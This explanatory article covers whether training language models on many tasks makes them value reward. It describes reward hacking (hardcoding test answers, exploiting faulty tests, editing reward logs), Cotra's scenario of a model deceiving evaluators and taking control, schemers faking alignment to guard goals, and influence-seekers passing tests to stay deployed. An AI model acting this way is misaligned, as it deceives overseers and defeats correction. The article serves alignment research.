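# Does training on many different tasks teach a model to value reward itself?

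## How models are trained on many tasks with one reward signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the same model on many kinds of task at once, including programming, mathematics, conversation and tool use.

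Some AI safety researchers suspect that training a model on many different tasks might teach it to pursue the reward, or the approval of whatever gives it, instead of trying to do the tasks well. Their reason is that the tasks have little in common apart from the reward.

### From predicting text to attempting tasks

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the model has to "predict the next token given prior tokens" (Wolfe, *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained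 the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Prediction is the model's only task at this stage, but it still learns a great deal about the world. Because the web contains plenty of writing about machine learning, the model can also describe deep learning at length, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

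Developers then usually have the model imitate example conversations, a step they call supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning starts from the result. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software draws a task from its collection, say a programming problem, and gives the model the text.
2. The model attempts the task several times. Each attempt is separate, and because the model picks its tokens partly by chance, the attempts differ.
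3. A grader scores each attempt. The grader is whatever produces the reward: a set of tests, a human rater, another model, a game's scoring program.
4. An algorithm changes the weights so that the choices in the better attempts become likelier and the choices in the worse ones less likely.

An environment is a task setting with its own inputs, permitted actions and grader. An episode is one attempt at the task, defined as the set of actions that share a reward. It may be a single chatbot reply, or several hours of a programming agent editing files and running commands.

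The fourth step is where the mathematics comes in. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, builds a whole family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, on one short expression. With the most common choice of score it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and Δθ is the change to them. The term π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. For a language model, the action is the next token, and the situation is the task plus everything written so far. The symbol ∇_θ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make this action more probable. The advantage, A, is how much better the attempt scored than some average. The weights move in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The sign ∝ means "proportional to",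 and the only factor left out is a step size.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) computes an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a programming problem 16 times and 4 attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all 16 had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem, whatever methods it had used. This is one reason developers throw out problems that the model already solves every time.

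Lambert explains that many of these algorithms also give every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful solution contains a pointless detour or a remark about what the tests probably check, the update makes these more likely along with the code that solved the task. Over thousands of attempts, the effects on useless parts tend to cancel out because those parts appear in failures about as often as in successes, while anything that correlates with high reward stays reinforced.

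### What reward does to a model

The reward enters the formula only through A, which multiplies a change to the weights. It is not part of s, the text that the model reads. The grader produces the number after the attempt is over, and the next attempt usually starts with no record of the last score. A language model in ordinary training therefore has no chance to see its reward and think about it, as a person working for a bonus does.

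Ringer, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. If someone told a hundred dogs to sit, bred from the ones that did and killed the rest, after enough generations the dogs would sit on command without ever having received a treat. On this view, reinforcement learning selects behaviour rather than offering an incentive for it. The comparison is loose, since training alters a single network rather than culling a population, but it correctly describes the role of reward.

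One exception is decision transformers, a family of models that take reward as an input. More commonly, the environment gives the model evidence about its reward. A programming agent can often run some tests and read the results, and a game may print the score after each move. The model then sees something closely tied to its reward while it is still working, even though the reward used to update its weights is calculated separately.

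Reward can shape a model without making the model want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a human who trains a system by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the system is tidying up, its computation is probably about trash and cans, so pressing the button strengthens habits such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". The system may later learn that the button exists and changes its weights, but that knowledge does not by itself make it care about the button.

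To want reward, a model would also need an internal representation of the reward or the grader, and it would have to choose its actions based on that representation. The formula neither requires this nor rules it out. Turner grants that the most direct way for it to happen is that a system already makes some decisions with reward in mind, and training strengthens that way of deciding. A model that sometimes writes better code because it has worked out what the tests check would fit this description. Researchers disagree about whether language models represent reward in a form that could guide their actions in this way.

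### A mix of four environments

A small invented training mix makes the multi-task case concrete. It has four environments, and one model trains on all of them.

| Environment | Input | Permitted actions | Grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Description of a function to write | Write, edit and run code | Unit tests: short programs that run the function on set inputs and check its outputs | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
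| Mathematics | A problem with a known answer | Reason in text, then state an answer | A program that compares the answer with the reference | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
| Chat | A user's message | Write a reply | A preference model: a second model that has learned from people's choices between replies | Between 0 and 1, higher for replies that people would probably prefer |
| Game | The rules and the current position | Make a move each turn | The game's scoring program | Final points as a share of the maximum |

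The all-or-nothing reward for code is realistic, since NVIDIA used the same rule for the competitive-programming problems in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The last column keeps every reward between 0 and 1 because the game's advantages would far outweigh the rest if the game gave thousands of points and the other environments gave at most 1.

What the four share is easiest to see in the objective, the quantity that training tries to raise. The version in *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on training one model to simulate human users across many settings, is typical. In simpler notation it comes to:

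$$J(\theta) = \sum_{d} p(d)\,\bar{R}_d(\theta)$$

Here p(d) is the probability that training draws a task from environment d, and R̄_d(θ) is the average reward that a model with weights θ earns there, as scored by that environment's own grader. The objective J is the sum of p(d) × R̄_d(θ) over all environments. If each of the four environments comes up a quarter of the time and the model averages 0.5 on code, 0.8 on mathematics, 0.6 on chat and 0.3 on the game, then J is 0.55. The four graders measure different things, but they all act on the same set of weights through the same kind of number, and in that sense the training has one reward signal.

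Real mixes are much larger. NVIDIA trained its previous models on each kind of task in a separate stage, but switched to training on all of them at once with *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). It trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 environments and 37 datasets, including mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, puzzles and tool use. Each update to the weights used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, for a total of 4,096 attempts from across the mixture. When NVIDIA tried training on one environment at a time, scores on other benchmarks fell severely. Learning in one environment evidently changes behaviour in others (researchers call this transfer) and can make it worse.

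The agent training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used 24,667 software tasks, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks that involve solving problems by running code, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 environments built by an AI agent. One general task, planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou under complicated budget rules, is hard to do but easy for a program to check. DeepSeek combined the agent, reasoning and human-preference training into a single stage.

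These counts are hard to compare because developers use "environment" to mean different things. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent across about 120,000 environments, but these are software problems graded by unit tests. NVIDIA's 21 environments differ far more from one another, both in subject and in how the reward is determined. Task diversity here means both the number of environments and how much they differ in content and grading. By the second measure, 120,000 software problems may be less diverse than the four rows of the table.

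Models are also not always trained on every task strictly at once. After the 21-environment stage, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super separately on long software tasks, because attempts at them are slow, and finished with a stage that used only a preference model. For the more recent Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA combined checkable tasks with human-preference training from the start of reinforcement learning, sending each attempt to the grader for its environment. But the larger of the two Nemotron 3.5 models then learned from several specialist models.

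### Reward-seeking, task-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and chooses its actions based on what it believes will score well. Its beliefs about the grader can be wrong. A task-seeking model chooses its actions because they accomplish the task, regardless of how the grader would score them. Both definitions depend on how a model chooses its actions, not on how much reward it gets.

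Reward hacking is behaviour that gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that humans trained to grab a ball, judging its success through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. A policy can learn such a trick without representing the grader at all. Højmark and colleagues make the same point with a boat-racing game in which the trained boat circled forever, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. They do not count the boat as reward-seeking, because it represented nothing about where its points came from. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with a sound grader may never hack anything, because doing the task properly is the best way to score.

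One problem in the code environment is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The instructions specify that for a list of even length, the function should return the average of the two middle values. Ten unit tests check the function. A task-seeking model writes a correct median function because it was instructed to. A reward-seeking model considers what the tests are likely to check, concludes that a correct median function is the surest way to pass all ten, and writes the same function. Both get a reward of 1. A model might instead write a function that checks for the ten test lists and returns a stored answer for each. This is reward hacking, and it also gets a reward of 1 if the reward depends only on the tests.

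Suppose that one of the tests is faulty and expects the lower of the two middle values. The task-seeking model follows the instructions, fails that test and gets 0. A reward-seeking model that has read the test file, or has seen this kind of error before, returns the lower value and gets 1. Developers know that such faults occur. DeepSeek, for example, uses an AI agent to check each coding task it builds for mismatches between the description and the tests, and for ways to cheat.

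As long as the tests are right, though, training can barely distinguish the two ways of working. The two correct functions earn the same reward and so the same advantage, and the formula has no term for the reasons behind an attempt. The models' written reasoning might differ, and where the reward includes a penalty for length, as it does for many of DeepSeek's tasks, extra thought about the tests slightly lowers the reward. Otherwise the update strengthens both ways of working equally. The usual remedy is to add training tasks on which the wrong aim and the right one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly, because whenever the two aims lead to different behaviour, the model that followed the grader gets the reward.

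## The argument that varied tasks favour valuing reward

A model trained only on programming can do well by caring about working code, and one trained only on a game by caring about points. If a model trains on programming, games, mathematics and conversation, each of these aims is useless in most of its training. High reward counts as success on every task, so some researchers expect varied training to favour reward-seeking.

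### Where the argument comes from

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gave the most detailed early version of the argument. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex using what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex first learns to predict and to imitate people. It then learns software development, games, forecasting and many other skills through reinforcement learning, with rewards that combine human judgments and automatic scores. Alex might earn reward for solving an olympiad problem quickly, writing code that runs efficiently and reads well, or giving business advice that works when people try it. In some games it might get a chance to cheat unnoticed, and Magma would give it far less reward for winning dishonestly than for losing honestly.

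Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety precautions. The scenario ends with Alex taking control from humans. Cotra calls it simplified and expects real development to be more gradual, but thinks the reasoning would still apply.

Cotra expects that by the end of training, Alex will understand how its training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra calls this situational awareness, and compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades. Such a model could "play the training game" by making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators, and knowingly going against their intentions whenever that earns more reward. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in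 the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by reporting it.

In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers whether using varied evaluators would make Alex honest. Some researchers hope so, because the mistakes of evaluators with different political views and blind spots might cancel out, leaving honesty as the one thing they all reward. Cotra accepts that Alex would be less sure who was grading it and might therefore manipulate people less often. But Alex would still know that it was a model in training. It could look for clues about who was likely to grade the current episode, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost anyone.

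Cotra adds that variety could make things worse. On a narrow set of tasks, Alex could rely on fixed habits that had worked before. No list of habits covers a very varied set with many tricky episodes, so Alex would probably do better by working out how to get the most reward in each episode. This advantage grows the more often Alex meets unfamiliar situations.

Ngo and colleagues start from a general heuristic: all else equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They describe three ways for an unwanted goal to have such a correlation:

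- **Graders make the same mistake on many tasks.** If people often reward answers that match their own false beliefs, a model may learn to be as convincing as possible.
- **The model fixates on the feedback mechanism.** It might aim to maximise the number that a supervisor records, for example.
- **Some feature of the tasks happens to go along with reward.** Many real tasks require acquiring resources, so a model might come to want resources in general.

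Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to break many, though not all, of the accidental correlations in the last group. The feedback mechanism, however, determines the reward in every environment. They argue that a model could in principle fixate on this mechanism even if every reward were correct, because influencing it directly can bring high reward in any task.

Højmark and colleagues argue similarly about current language models. Tracking the grader's preferences, they argue, is a general strategy that scores well across many environments, so further reinforcement learning should make models more likely to discover and rely on it. They also report signs of this trend in an OpenAI model.

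### The argument in five premises

The argument seems to need five premises, though none of these sources sets it out step by step. Here, a "motive" is whatever inside the model leads it to choose one action over another.

1. Training strengthens the motives that led to reward.
2. If a motive helps with only one kind of task, training strengthens it only on that kind of task.
3. If a motive helps with every kind of task, training strengthens it on all of them.
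4. The motive to get reward, or the grader's approval, is the only one that helps with every kind of task.
5. The model can form this motive early enough for training to strengthen it.

If all five are true, then when a model trains on varied tasks, more of the tasks strengthen the motive to get reward than strengthen any other motive. The mix of four environments from the previous section is an example.

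| Candidate aim | Code | Mathematics | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the program work | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Solve the equation | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Please the user | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Score points | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| Get high reward | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Follow the instructions | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

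Each environment supplies a quarter of the tasks, so in 1,000 tasks, training has about 250 chances to strengthen the motive to please the user and up to 1,000 to strengthen the motive to get reward. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that models this process mathematically, adds that the argument holds only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others.

The last row is a problem for premise 4, because following the instructions also raises reward in all four environments, as long as the graders check what the instructions ask for. Neither Cotra nor Ngo and colleagues hold the premise this strictly. Cotra mentions drives to understand the world and to work efficiently, which could also raise reward on many tasks, and Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources. A weaker version of the premise, that few motives raise reward as consistently as valuing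 reward does, is easier to defend.

On premise 5, Cotra argues that Alex may understand reward before reinforcement learning begins, because it has read many papers on the subject, and that it could start maximising reward almost immediately. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives reasons to doubt that knowing about reward would lead a model to pursue it.

Premises 1 to 5 also don't establish that reward-seeking will replace narrower aims. A model could keep four separate aims, use each in its own environment, and earn exactly as much reward as a model that aims at reward. Cotra's point about novelty strengthens the argument, because four narrow aims give no guidance in a fifth environment. A model that trains in thousands of environments would need a very long list of aims, so a single general one seems simpler. But this is a reason to expect some general aim, and following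 the instructions would do as well as seeking reward.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People use the argument to support at least three conclusions, and these need different premises.

The most modest claim is that task diversity removes narrow proxies, meaning unintended aims that go along with reward only in particular settings. This claim needs only premises 1 and 2 and the condition that pursuing the proxy lowers reward on some of the tasks. If a model has a bad habit that it uses only when it writes code, adding coding problems on which the habit fails helps remove it, but adding mathematics problems does not.

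Showing that diversity favours models that reason about their graders takes more. It requires premises 1, 3 and 5, along with the weaker version of premise 4, because thinking about the grader has to work more reliably than most alternatives but doesn't have to be the only thing that does. This conclusion also leaves open what the model ultimately values. Cotra considers an Alex whose real goal is to help people. Acting on that goal straightforwardly would sometimes lose reward, so training would push this Alex to play the training game as well. In Cotra's view, many different goals would lead to exactly the same behaviour during training.

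The argument's strongest conclusion is that training on varied tasks produces models that value reward for its own sake. This requires all five premises, including the strict version of premise 4, plus a reason to expect models to value reward as an end rather than a means. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats reward or approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which pursues approval to protect some other objective. Both act on their beliefs about the grader in every environment, so premise 3 gives no reason to expect one over the other.

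Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers a possible reason. It compares fitness-seekers, a broader category that includes reward-seekers, with schemers, which do what training favours only because this serves a long-term goal of their own. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to check that doing so serves its goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes the schemer's behaviour and might disappear, leaving a simple fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but it assumes that training removes reasoning that doesn't affect behaviour, and the premises about task diversity don't support that assumption.

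### What CoinRun showed about narrow proxies

The modest conclusion is the easiest to test, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested it on small game-playing networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

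A program generated the training levels with many different layouts, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same reward in every level, so adding more levels of that kind would not have separated the two.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels made agents much better at pursuing the coin, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and also trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent could then find coins anywhere in a level.

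The raw scores in these experiments can be misleading, because an agent that only runs right will bump into some coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental hits by estimating how often an agent would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible.

Other games needed more variation than CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. It learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

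Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variation ordinary training needed to produce the intended goal in three maze games. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy can do badly on it at the true goal. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In one game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. The other two games needed about 10%, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

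They also proved a result that explains why a small share can fail. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels and suppose that the total reward on any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so on average it falls short of the best possible agent by

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 \;=\; \alpha.$$

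In practice, training rarely finds the best agent. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting agent may pursue the proxy. The proof establishes only that this is possible, but it also happened in the experiments.

A better choice of levels can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that repeatedly train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the reward available. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, these tend to be distinguishing levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, these methods produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. They were less reliable in the most complex of the three games, where it was hard to estimate how much reward a level offered.

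These results support the view that diversity removes narrow proxies, provided that it includes enough cases where the proxy fails. They are much weaker evidence about reward-seeking. In CoinRun, getting the coin is both the task and the source of the reward, so an agent that goes for the coin could count as pursuing either. These small networks had also never read anything about graders or training.

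The remedy also depends on the reward being reliable on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. An agent that pursues the proxy on those levels then loses reward. But if the proxy is reward itself, a model that predicts its grader correctly won't lose reward by pursuing it on any level.

### Faulty graders and perfect graders

How strongly training favours a reward-seeking model over a task-seeking one depends on the graders' mistakes. If the model can recognise and exploit a mistake, as with the faulty median test from the previous section, reward-seeking earns more reward.

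Cotra thinks such opportunities would be common in Alex's training. Evaluators have false beliefs, respond to charm and underestimate slow or widely spread harms. Alex might also find security holes, such as a way to edit the record of its actions before anyone reviewed it, although Cotra is less sure how often it would use them. Cotra thinks more careful evaluators would not solve the problem, because Alex would learn what gets past them. Even if only a few such situations remained, the most rewarding strategy would be to play the training game and watch for them.

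However, training does not always find the most rewarding strategy, and the result about rare levels applies here too. If 1% of tasks have an exploitable fault and each task's reward is between 0 and 1, a model that always does the task as intended averages at most 0.01 less reward than an equally skilled model that exploits the faults. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average might leave the first model unchanged.

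On the other hand, rare faults can have a large influence late in training. Suppose a model has learned to solve every sound problem in the code environment, so that every attempt at them passes and they no longer change the weights. On the faulty median problem, 4 of 16 attempts return the value that the test expects and get a positive advantage, while the 12 that return the correct value get a negative one. The whole update then comes from the one problem that rewards the wrong answer. Developers who discard problems that the model always solves would raise the share of faulty ones among the rest, unless they also fix the faults.

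With perfect graders, this pressure disappears, because the two kinds of model get the same reward if they are equally skilled. The reward-seeking model may even do slightly worse. Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes wrong about what graders reward or whether a grader is present, and a model that relies on a wrong guess can lose reward on a task it could have done properly.

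When two aims earn equal reward in training, other features of training determine which one the model learns, such as which is simpler to learn or came first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting models to report what they know, includes a general result that if the training data are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce a model that pursues the different goal in new situations. The result does not give the probability of this.

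Cotra agrees that if Magma removed every opportunity to gain by deceiving its evaluators, honesty and playing the training game would earn the same reward, and it would be unclear which one Alex had learned. Cotra still thinks playing the training game is more likely, but explicitly chooses not to defend that view in the essay.

Some people argue that honesty is simpler for a model than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Cotra thinks an effect like this could possibly tip a model towards honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, though this is far from certain. Cotra's main reason for expecting models to play the training game instead is that human evaluators have such large blind spots that honesty would earn significantly less. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much reward a model loses by being honest and doing its tasks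 as intended. That amount will differ depending on whether a human rater or a well-checked set of unit tests assigns the reward.

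## What valuing reward could mean

In the four environments of the example mix, reward depends on ten passing tests, an answer that matches a reference, a preference model's score, and the final points in a game. These have almost nothing in common except that each helps determine how the weights change, so "get high reward" may not be a single aim that helps in all four, even though it looks like one.

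A model that values reward therefore needs an aim abstract enough to cover all four, and it has to work out what counts as reward in each environment. On the median problem it has to consider unit tests, and in a conversation it has to consider which replies people tend to prefer. A model whose only aim is working code can skip this step, so it can't make a mistake there. Researchers disagree about how hard this abstract aim is to learn, but even a model that has learned it could value several different things.

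### Which part of the process the model values

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, divides the reward process into stages: collecting information about what the model did, evaluating it, storing the resulting number, and using that number to update the weights. A model could care about any of these. During training it hardly matters which, because doing well at one stage nearly always means doing well at the others.

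The difference appears when the reward is not the same at every stage. Suppose the code environment writes each reward to a log file, while the algorithm uses a separate copy. A model that values the logged number will edit the file if it finds a way to, although this does nothing to strengthen its behaviour. A model that values the number used in the update would ignore the log. Redwood Research expects that this model would overwrite the number used in the update if it found a bug that let it, even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low.

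Carlsmith also distinguishes the reward process from what it rewards. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it might come to want either the coins or a good evaluation. Carlsmith compares these two possibilities to an engineer who wants to make good widgets and one who wants good performance reviews, but admits that the distinction isn't always clear. In the chat environment, the preference model rewards replies that people would probably prefer, so a model that wants people to prefer its replies is arguably aiming at both the task and the evaluation.

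Højmark and colleagues use "grader" to include a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation and a monitor that watches a deployed model. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of inputs. A model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. That model would be partly reward-seeking without having the single aim across tasks that the argument from task diversity predicts.

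### From an action to influence in deployment

Redwood Research organises the possible aims with a causal graph, part of what it calls the behavioral selection model (2025). The idea is that training strengthens a motive to the extent that the motive leads to actions that cause it to be strengthened. A simplified version for the code environment is a single chain, in which each arrow means "causes":

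$$\text{action} \to \text{tests passed} \to \text{reward} \to \text{return} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{later effects}$$

Deployment is the period when people use the model for real work. A motive has influence during deployment if it affects what the model does. The return from an action is the total reward that follows it, possibly with later rewards counting for less.

We can predict how training will treat a motive by finding its target on the chain and checking whether the actions that achieve that target also increase the motive's influence. Actions that pass tests increase it in the code environment, but the chat environment has no tests. Actions that earn reward increase it in every environment. Redwood Research calls a motive fitness-seeking if its target is influence in deployment or something just before it on the chain. Scheming has a target further along, such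 as long-term power, which influence would help bring about. A mixture of narrow motives, each suited to its own kind of task, can also earn the maximum reward.

| Aim | What the model wants | A case that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | High reward for the current attempt | It takes the reward even if developers will retrain it as a result |
| Return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the current action | It puts this action's return ahead of the other actions in the attempt |
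| Influence in deployment | To affect what the deployed model does | It gives up reward now to remain in use |
| A later effect (scheming) | For example, long-term power | It gives up deployment if another plan serves the goal better |

Redwood Research describes these as idealised cases and expects real motives to be mixed. One way to tell them apart is what it calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container and watch what it does. In theory, a model that cares only about reward on the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive. A model that wants influence in deployment would behave well because it expects developers not to deploy a model that fails the test.

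The test works only if the model believes the offer. The model might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it did. If they do train against failures, a reward-seeking model may learn not to believe such offers, and would then pass the test.

### Reward on the episode and return on the action

The first two aims in the table are easy to confuse, and in most current training of language models they lead to the same behaviour. Let r_t be the reward that arrives at step t. The return on the action at that step is

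$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that an attempt has three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 5, and that γ is 0.5. The return on the first action is 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25. The second action has a return of 2.5 and the third has a return of 5. Basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to its own return.

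Language models usually get a single reward R at the end of an attempt. If later rewards count in full, so that γ = 1, then

$$G_1 = G_2 = \dots = G_T = R,$$

where T is the last step. If a chat reply gets a reward of 0.8, every token in it has a return of 0.8. A model that wants a high return on its current action and one that wants a high reward for the whole reply would write the same thing, so training can't favour one over the other.

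Unequal returns don't necessarily put the two aims in conflict either. In the three-step example, the third action's return excludes the reward at step one, but that action can't affect that reward anyway. Redwood Research notes that with this kind of discounting, a model that chooses each action to maximize that action's return has no reason to interfere with how it will choose the next one.

Conflict arises when training applies different standards to the actions in one attempt. One method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds a separate approval score to the return on each action. Clipping, a common safeguard, can create conflict less deliberately. It limits how far one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%, and beyond that limit a higher return brings no extra reinforcement. To illustrate roughly, suppose any return above 2 counts as 2. A one-in-ten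 chance of a return of 20 averages 2, but only 0.2 after clipping, which is less than a certain return of 1. Training would then favor a motive to seek reinforcement directly over a motive to gamble on very high returns.

Redwood Research thinks return-seeking is less plausible when each action is a single token, because the model has little room to work out the best choice within one token, though it could do most of that reasoning in advance. If such models do arise, they might be safer, since a single action can't accomplish much and the model has no built-in reason to make one action help the others. Redwood Research puts little weight on this safety argument, because even a slight willingness to cooperate might be enough for the model to coordinate its actions.

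The boundaries of an episode matter too. If a model does a job and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the work and the check are two episodes, even if they appear in one transcript. A model that wants reward only for the current episode would have no reason to hide its earlier mistakes during the check. Carlsmith warns against confusing this desire with wanting as much reward as possible over all time. Training pushes a model to get reward within the episode and does not reward it for giving up some of that reward to gain more later.

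### Why task diversity does not single out reward

Redwood Research accepts that a goal might have an advantage if it applies in every context. But the goals of return and of influence in deployment apply as widely as the goal of reward, so training on varied tasks could strengthen them just as often. Redwood Research concludes that among fitness-seekers, "reward seekers aren't particularly privileged".

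Which aim does best then depends on details of training that have little to do with the number of tasks. For example, DeepSeek's method calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75. If one of them could make the other three fail, the average would fall to 0.0625 and its advantage would rise to 0.9375, although its reward would still be 1. Redwood Research points out that this method could favour a motive to score higher than rival attempts. The attempts normally run separately, so a model would rarely get the chance to interfere, but the example shows that an attempt could be reinforced more strongly without earning more reward.

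Besides reward, testing before release affects which motives reach deployment, because developers may retrain or discard models that behave badly. This can filter out reward-seeking models that expose themselves in an honest test, but an influence-seeking model tries to pass. Repeatedly removing visible reward-seekers could therefore leave developers with a model whose aim is harder to detect.

Redwood Research also lists the possibility of a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever training rewards. Given the faulty median test, it might return the lower middle value and sincerely believe this is what the user wants. It would behave much like a reward-seeker, but evidence that the user wanted the correct median might change its behaviour.

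This weakens the argument's strongest conclusion, that varied training leads a model to value reward for its own sake. It matters less for the broader worry about models that work out what training favours and act on it. Any of these models would have reason to exploit the faulty test if it expected the lower value to score well and saw little risk of getting caught.

### Seeking reward as a means to something else

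Scheming also applies across tasks, since a model with a long-term goal can decide on every task that high reward will serve that goal. Carlsmith compares the terminal reward-seeker to an employee who simply likes good performance reviews, and the instrumental one to an employee who wants a raise to buy a nicer house. An instrumental reward-seeker's goal needn't involve power. For example, a model might want its developers to get raises and believe that its high scores would help. Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for a model that seeks reward to gain power for itself or other AIs.

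The usual explanation for scheming is that a model wants to protect its goal from training. Carlsmith borrows an example in which developers train a robot to go to location A, but the robot wants to go to location B. If it heads for B during training, the training algorithm will change it, so it goes to A until training ends and then goes to B.

Whether the extra reasoning would survive training depends partly on how much computation it uses. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. A schemer that spends ten of them working out why it should seek reward uses 0.1% of the available steps before starting on the task. Schemers can have a huge range of long-term goals, including ones that are simpler to store. But Carlsmith estimates that even a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity, so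 a simpler goal would save very little. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation. It compares computing steps with storage, which are different resources, and a model that could remember its decision would not have to reason it out each time.

Even reasoning that takes almost no computation might fade from disuse. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. During that time, a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would end up with the same values and a new skill. The altruist seems more likely to end up loving well-stacked bricks, especially if a mind's values and abilities are intertwined.

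The analogy supports the claim that a means can become an end, but not that the end would be reward. Someone who came to love stacking bricks would be task-seeking. Carlsmith also mentions the altruist becoming obsessed with controlling the machine, which would be closer to reward-seeking.

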